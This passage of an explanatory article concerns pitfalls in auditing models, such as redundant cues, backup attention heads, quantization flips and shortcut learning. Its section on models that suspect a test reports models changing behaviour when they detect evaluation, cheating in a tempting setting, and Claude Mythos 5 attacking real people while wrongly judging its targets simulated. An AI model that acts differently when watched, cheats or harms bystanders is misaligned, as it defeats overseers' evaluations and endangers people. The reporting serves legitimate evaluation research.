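where $x$ is the question and $T$ the tool. If the chance of a correct answer is the same with and without a search, searching more often leaves the reward unchanged. The answer-format instruction lowered accuracy more, but an agent trained without any cue also lost about five points when the team added this instruction, so the searches can explain only part of the drop.

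When the mathematics problems used in training included cues that suggested code, the agent did not develop a similar habit of running code on factual questions. It had improved a lot at factual questions during training but hardly at all at mathematics. Yang and colleagues suspect that the agent picks up a shortcut only for a tool it has learned to use well. This is a plausible guess, but it rests on only two kinds of task.

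Subtracting half a point for each tool call that a language model judged unnecessary almost eliminated the extra searches without reducing overall accuracy on the mathematics problems. The judging model did not need information about the cue, but the developers had to realise that they needed to grade tool calls.

### Models that suspect a test

A model that recognises an audit may behave differently than it would in real use. AISI reported in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) that, in 96% of pre-release test runs, Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated. Google's Gemini 4 Argon wrote in its reasoning that evaluators were reading it, according to the Chinese news site 凤凰网 in *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026).

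A model that considers whether it is being tested does not necessarily behave differently. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites work by Knecht and colleagues in which reasoning models' statements that they were being tested had little effect on their behaviour. Other experiments found large effects. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026), Claude Fable 5.2 cheated in 34% of attempts in a setting that tempts models to cheat, but in only 7% when the prompt began with a line saying that the setting was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. The same line barely changed the rate for Fable 5.1 (57% to 53%). This was a quick test of a single added line, and peralice calls the results tentative.

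Suspecting a test can also make a model behave worse. Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026) describes a study by Joy Hsu and Sam Arnesen of OpenAI, who compared how six models behaved on a test of whether they respect warnings and in roughly similar cases from real use. All six did worse on the test, by 10 to 37 percentage points. The models' beliefs about what the test measured seemed to matter most. They succeeded in 61.3% of attempts when they guessed its purpose correctly, but in only 22.8% when they thought it measured resistance to malicious instructions, which calls for the opposite behaviour.

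Signs of a test are mostly absent in real use, so more tests of the same kind will not show how a model behaves without them. Auditors can add or remove these signs, as peralice did, or compare test results with records of real use, as Hsu and Arnesen did. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) recounts that one outside evaluator refused to assess a model's alignment because the model mentioned being tested so often.

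Bad behaviour in a test is evidence even if the model believes that nothing in the test is real. During an AISI security test in July 2026, Claude Mythos 5 tried to attack real people who had nothing to do with the task. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) found that in later simulations of the incident, the model often concluded for invalid reasons that its targets were simulated. It also frequently attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people.

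## Interpreting unchanged accuracy after a rule is removed

An auditor who suspects that a model uses a wrong rule can switch the rule off and measure accuracy again. If accuracy stays the same, the simplest explanation is that the model never used the rule. *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (Lee, Liu and colleagues, 2026) cites an example from Srikanth and Rudinger, in which natural language inference models did not necessarily use the available shortcut of reading only one of the two sentences.

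But accuracy also stays the same if another part of the model does the same job, if the test lacks cases where the rule matters, or if removing the rule corrects as many answers as it makes wrong. The same applies when a developer compresses a model or replaces it with a simpler one.

### An example with two redundant cues

A hypothetical X-ray classifier adds up votes for or against pneumonia. The style of the metal marker in the corner has three votes, the contrast of the image has three, and the appearance of the lungs has one. Marker and contrast both depend on the hospital, so in ordinary test data they always agree, and they are right 95% of the time. The appearance of the lungs gives the right answer 70% of the time, whatever the hospital. An auditor also edits images to make a balanced test set, in which all combinations of marker, contrast and diagnosis are equally common.

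| Evidence switched off | Accuracy, ordinary test set | Accuracy, balanced test set |
|---|---|---|
| None | 95% | 60% |
| Marker | 95% | 50% |
| Contrast | 95% | 50% |
| Marker and contrast | 70% | 70% |
| Lungs | 95% | 50% |

When only the marker is removed, the contrast still outweighs the lungs by three to one, so no answers change on the ordinary test set. The same is true when only the contrast is removed. Removing both lowers accuracy by 25 percentage points.

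On the balanced set, the marker and contrast cancel each other in half of the cases, so the model's prediction depends on the lungs and is right 70% of the time. In the other half, the prediction follows the two shortcuts and is right 50% of the time. The intact model's accuracy is therefore $0.5\times50\%+0.5\times70\%=60\%$. With only the marker switched off, the prediction follows the contrast in every case and accuracy falls to 50%. Removing one of the two shortcuts makes this model worse on data where the shortcuts don't predict the label, but the ordinary test set doesn't show the loss.

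### Networks that compensate for a missing part

Large networks also compensate for missing parts, though usually not completely. In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) studied a language model with seven billion parameters as it completed 1,209 factual statements, such as which sport an athlete plays. They replaced the output of one attention layer, which moves information between tokens, with its output on other prompts. They tracked the raw score of the answer that the intact model had ranked first.

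For layers in the middle of the network, changes in later layers restored about 70% of the lost score. If a layer had contributed 1.0 to the score, the measured drop would be only about 0.3. Some of the compensation came from a later attention layer that contributed more than before. The rest came from layers that normally lower the leading answer's score and now lowered it less. Earlier researchers had attributed this kind of compensation to dropout, a training technique that randomly switches off parts of a network, but this model was trained without it.

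*Conditional Co-Ablation* (Gong, Lu and colleagues, 2026) describes an example in GPT-2 small, an early language model. After "Mary and John went to the store; John gave a drink to", the model should continue with "Mary". Three attention heads (units within attention layers) help produce the name. Removing all three changes Mary's lead over John, originally 2.57, by only 0.28. Accuracy would change even less, because it depends only on which name is ahead. Removing the three heads together with eight known backup heads does 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of their separate effects.

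To find such backups, Gong and colleagues measure the effect of removing each head twice, once in the intact model and once after removing the main heads:

$$\text{comp}_u(S)=\mathcal{E}(\delta z_{u\mid S})-\mathcal{E}(\delta z_u).$$

Here $u$ is the head under test and $S$ is the set of main heads. The first term is the size of the change in the output when $u$ is removed with $S$ already missing, and the second is the size of the change when $u$ alone is removed. A backup has a high value, while a head that never matters, or matters equally in both conditions, has a value near zero. The ranking separated the eight backups from the other candidates with an AUC of 0.941, compared with 0.665 for the best method that examined only the intact model. However, the auditor has to choose the right $S$. The AUC was about 0.40 when the team instead removed other sets of three heads whose removal did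 similar damage.

The word "backup" suggests a part that switches on after damage. Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, argue that the compensating parts are already active in the intact model, where they oppose the part that the researchers later remove. They studied four language models that judged statements true or false, and varied the signal of the one or two neurons that contributed most to the verdict. A strength $\lambda$ of 1 is the normal signal, 0 is no signal, and −1 is the signal for the opposite verdict. The contribution of a later component to the correct verdict roughly followed a straight line,

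$$E(\lambda)=\text{own}+\gamma\lambda.$$

Suppose $\text{own}=0$ and $\gamma=-2$. The component then subtracts 2 from the correct verdict's lead in the intact model and nothing when the signal is gone. Removing a neuron that adds 5 therefore lowers the lead by only 3. Of 81 later components, 68 responded reliably to the signal, and 52 of these opposed it. That proportion may not hold elsewhere, because the team had selected components linked to words for truth and falsehood.

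A wrong rule can survive the removal if a backup performs the missing part's function, but the model need not contain a second copy of the rule if another component has merely stopped opposing the removed part. In either case, a small effect from the removal is poor evidence that the part was unimportant.

### Image models with several shortcuts

*A Whac-A-Mole Dilemma* (Li, Evtimov and colleagues, 2023) introduced UrbanCars, a dataset for studying models that can use more than one shortcut. Each picture shows a car on a background, next to another object. The background and the object usually match the car's class. *Inference Dynamics* (2026) reports that the object matches 95% of the time.

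*Peel, Don't Whack* (2026) compares training methods on this dataset. The table shows the accuracy of four of them on ordinary images and on images where one or both cues point to the wrong class.

| Training | Ordinary | Background misleads | Object misleads | Both mislead | Worst group |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 98.5% | 90.2% | 88.4% | 37.1% | 20.0% |
| SPARE | 98.0% | 90.7% | 91.9% | 52.6% | 32.3% |
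| Sebra | 91.9% | 88.1% | 77.1% | 68.7% | 60.3% |
| ShortcutProbe | 94.3% | 91.2% | 91.0% | 91.4% | 88.5% |

With standard training, accuracy drops by eight or ten points when one cue is misleading and by 61 when both are. Accuracy on ordinary test data hardly reflects these drops. If the background misleads as often as the object, in 5% of pictures, and independently of it, both mislead in only $0.05^2=0.25\%$ of pictures, so the 61-point drop lowers ordinary accuracy by about 0.15 points.

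Li and colleagues report that, on both UrbanCars and ImageNet, methods that reduced a model's reliance on one shortcut increased its reliance on others. Sebra's results fit this pattern. A misleading background lowered accuracy by 3.8 points with Sebra, compared with 8.3 under standard training, but a misleading object lowered it by 14.8 points, compared with 10.1. The larger drop for the misleading object may be chance, because the 14.8 figure had a standard deviation of eight points over three runs. Sebra also did much better than standard training when both cues were misleading.

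In this comparison, nearly unchanged accuracy on ordinary images went with low worst-group accuracy. The methods that stayed within 0.6 points of standard training on ordinary images all had a worst-group accuracy below 33%. ShortcutProbe lost 4.2 points on those images and had by far the best worst-group accuracy.

### Compressed models that change their answers

Developers often quantize a model, which means storing its weights with fewer bits, and check that its accuracy has barely moved. Dutta, Kwatra and colleagues (2024), in *Accuracy is Not All You Need*, counted "flips", the answers that change from right to wrong or from wrong to right. Shewale, Kumar and Yadav (2026), in *The Vulnerability Window*, did the same for reward models and AI judges, which choose the better of two responses. These are some of the results from both studies:

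| Model | Compression | Test | Change in accuracy (points) | Flips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 4-bit | PIQA (everyday physics) | 0.00 | 6.1% |
| Llama 2 13B | 4-bit | MMLU (exam questions) | −0.14 | 6.5% |
| Llama 2 70B | 4-bit | MMLU | −0.78 | 5.7% |
| Command R+ | 8-bit | GSM8K (school mathematics) | 0.00 | 12.4% |
| Llama 3.2 1B reward model | 4-bit | RewardBench (pairs of responses) | −0.03 | 4.0% |
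| Qwen2.5 7B judge | 4-bit | RewardBench | +0.07 | 6.4% |

Compression does not always have this effect. One 8-bit method flipped only 0.3% of the 70B model's MMLU answers. Dutta and colleagues also removed weights, or whole layers at the end of a network. The number of flips rose steadily as they removed more, even where accuracy barely changed.

Gains and losses nearly cancel because wrong answers change far more readily than right ones, even though a wrong answer to a four-option question has only one way to become right. In the published figures for the 4-bit version of the 70B model, about 3.2 of every 100 answers went from right to wrong, 2.4 from wrong to right, and another 2.4 from one wrong option to another. Overall, 13.2% of wrong answers changed, compared with 5.0% of right ones, because the model was less sure of its wrong answers. On average, its first choice led the second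 by 0.76 in probability when it was right and by 0.43 when it was wrong.

Shewale and colleagues describe the chance of a flip with a formula,

$$P(\text{flip})=\Phi\!\left(-\frac{|m|}{\sigma}\right),$$

where $m$ is the preferred response's lead before compression, $\sigma$ is the typical size of the error that compression adds to the lead, and $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. A decision with a lead of $\sigma$ flips 16% of the time, and one with a lead of $2\sigma$ only about 2% of the time. The formula overestimated the total number of flips in all 30 tests on reward models and sometimes underestimated it for judges, but it shows that compression mostly changes close calls.

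Such flips may or may not matter to users. When reward models chose the best of 64 solutions to a mathematics problem, quantization changed the chosen solution for 14.6% to 65.7% of problems, depending on the model and method. It changed the final answer for only 2.6% to 9.6%, since many solutions lead to the same answer. When Dutta and colleagues had GPT-4 grade longer responses, the 70B model's average fell from 7.4 to 7.0 out of ten with 4-bit quantization, but the 13B model's rose from 6.5 to 6.8. They attributed the rise to noise in the grading, which also makes the 70B model's drop less certain.

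### Classifying images from a few pixels

Accuracy can stay almost the same even when nearly the whole input is removed. *Overinterpretation reveals image classification model pathologies* (Carter, Jain and colleagues, 2021) reports a test on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. A program masked each photograph's pixels one at a time, always choosing the pixel that least affected the network's confidence in its answer, until only 5% were left. A network with 95.2% accuracy on whole photographs had 94.8% accuracy on the masked ones. Four people classified a sample of the masked photographs with 19.2% accuracy, compared with 10% for guessing.

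On CIFAR-10, new networks trained and tested only on masked photographs reached 95.0% accuracy. On ImageNet, with 90% of each photograph masked, new networks reached 71.4%. This result is less striking because it is about six points below the original network's accuracy on whole photographs.

These results show that a few apparently meaningless pixels can be enough to classify a picture, but a network may still use the object when the whole picture is available. The new networks may also have succeeded because the program chose the pixels with the help of a network that had seen the whole picture, so the positions of the remaining pixels could encode that network's answer. When the program kept a random 5% of pixels instead, new networks of the same design reached only 51% accuracy. That is still far above chance, so even random pixels carry some information, probably including colour.

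Hiding a random fifth of the pixels during training and testing reduced the problem somewhat. It lowered accuracy on ordinary photographs by one point but raised it from 75.1% to 80.4% on photographs with noise, blur and similar defects.

### Explanations that match only the accuracy

Researchers sometimes explain a complicated model with a simple stand-in, such as a short list of rules, and cite the stand-in's accuracy as support for the explanation. In the X-ray example, the rule "follow the marker" matches the full classifier on every ordinary test image. But the rule leaves out the contrast and the lungs, and it matches the classifier on only 75% of the balanced set.

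An explanation of one network may not apply to another, even one of the same design. Carter and colleagues took the pixels that were enough for one network to classify 94.8% of the photographs and showed them to a second copy trained in the same way. The copy was right on only 25.8%. Those pixels would therefore be a poor explanation of how the second network classifies photographs, although both networks are about equally accurate on whole photographs.

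A circuit consists of parts of the original model, so it should be a better guide to how the model works, but it can be incomplete. The three main heads in GPT-2 explain much of how the intact model picks the name "Mary", but not why the model still picks that name after those heads are removed. When Gong and colleagues added the heads their method had found, a measure of the circuit's incompleteness fell from 0.47 to 0.24.

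Lee and colleagues give an example of a neuron with two possible meanings that fit the training data equally well. A model translating "The doctor lost a stethoscope" into Spanish has to choose a gender for the doctor, and one neuron determines whether it chooses the masculine "el". In the training data, all doctors are men and all men are doctors, so the neuron could stand for "doctor" or for "male". If it stands for "doctor", the model is inferring gender from a profession, which may be an unwanted bias, whereas if it stands for "male", the model is simply expressing the person's gender. Switching the neuron off has the same effect on this data either way. Sentences about female doctors and about men in other jobs would distinguish the two meanings.

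Lee and colleagues require interpretations to be falsifiable, reproducible and predictive. A falsifiable interpretation specifies a result that would refute it. A reproducible one holds up across repeated runs and on other kinds of data, and a predictive one forecasts what the model will do in new situations. They rate four families of methods on these criteria and find that none clearly meets all three. For instance, they rate sparse autoencoders as not reproducible and as "maybe" on the other two.

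Requiring predictions is the most useful of the three criteria, because a claim is also falsifiable if it makes a prediction that can fail. Reproducibility is harder to apply. Lee and colleagues at first require a reproducible interpretation to hold outside the training data, which would exclude one reading of the neuron, but they later call both readings reproducible and use predictions to choose between them. Rating whole families of methods is also rather coarse, since one method can produce both testable and untestable claims. For example, SHIFT's claim that certain features carried gender was testable, because it implied a result on balanced data that might not have occurred.

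Lee and colleagues hope that researchers could find signs of such a bias in a model's internals before anyone has tested the model on sentences about a female doctor. Overlap between the internal directions for gender and profession would be a good reason to write such sentences, but researchers would still have to check the model's translations to confirm the bias.

### What to measure instead

The easiest addition to an accuracy check is to count the changed answers and read some of them. If the auditor switched off a rule about asthma, most of the changed answers should be for patients with asthma. Some answers may change for trivial reasons, such as a restart, different software or a different grouping of inputs into batches. *Sirius-Tiamat* (2026) cites work by Blagojevich and Sunderland that counts only the changes in excess of this background number. An auditor can estimate the background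 by running the unedited model twice under slightly different conditions.

Counting changed answers does not help with the redundant X-ray cues, because removing one of them changes no answers on ordinary data. The auditor has to remove both and compare the joint effect with the separate ones:

$$\Delta_{12}-\Delta_1-\Delta_2=25-0-0=25\text{ points}.$$

A large positive result means that each part can largely replace the other. Testing all pairs quickly takes a lot of compute. The 67 features in the professor-nurse circuit, for example, form 2,211 pairs. The method of Gong and colleagues needs fewer tests because it tests each remaining part only twice, once with a suspected set present and once with that set removed. Removing many parts can also damage a model in general, so the auditor should compare the result with the effect of removing the same number of unrelated parts.

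Worst-group accuracy and accuracy on a balanced test set show whether the edit helped where the cue misleads. With several suspected cues, the balanced set needs cases where they contradict each other and cases where they all mislead. *Inference Dynamics* does something similar with UrbanCars by replacing the background and removing the object in the same picture.

The groups must also be large enough to give a reliable estimate of accuracy. Delzer and Bender found that choosing between models or settings was unreliable when the validation data had too few minority cases. With two images in a group, accuracy can only be 0%, 50% or 100%. With 100 images and an accuracy of 80%, the 95% confidence interval still extends about eight percentage points in each direction.

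Ordinary accuracy is still worth checking because it can reveal that an edit has damaged performance on the intended task. Four-bit quantization lowered Command R+'s accuracy on school mathematics from 69.5% to 50.3%. In the smallest reward model that Shewale and colleagues tested, one 4-bit method made 265 decisions worse and 101 better, lowering accuracy from 87.5% to 82.0%. The drop in accuracy was statistically significant in 15 of the 24 combinations in their main comparison, even after correcting for the number of tests, so their description of the accuracy check as close to blind is too strong.

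A drop in accuracy does not prove damage, because it can also come from the loss of a shortcut. A shortcut can also hide damage. In the X-ray example, switching off the model's use of the lungs leaves ordinary accuracy at 95%, because the marker and the contrast still determine every prediction. On the balanced set, accuracy falls from 60% to 50%, the same as guessing.
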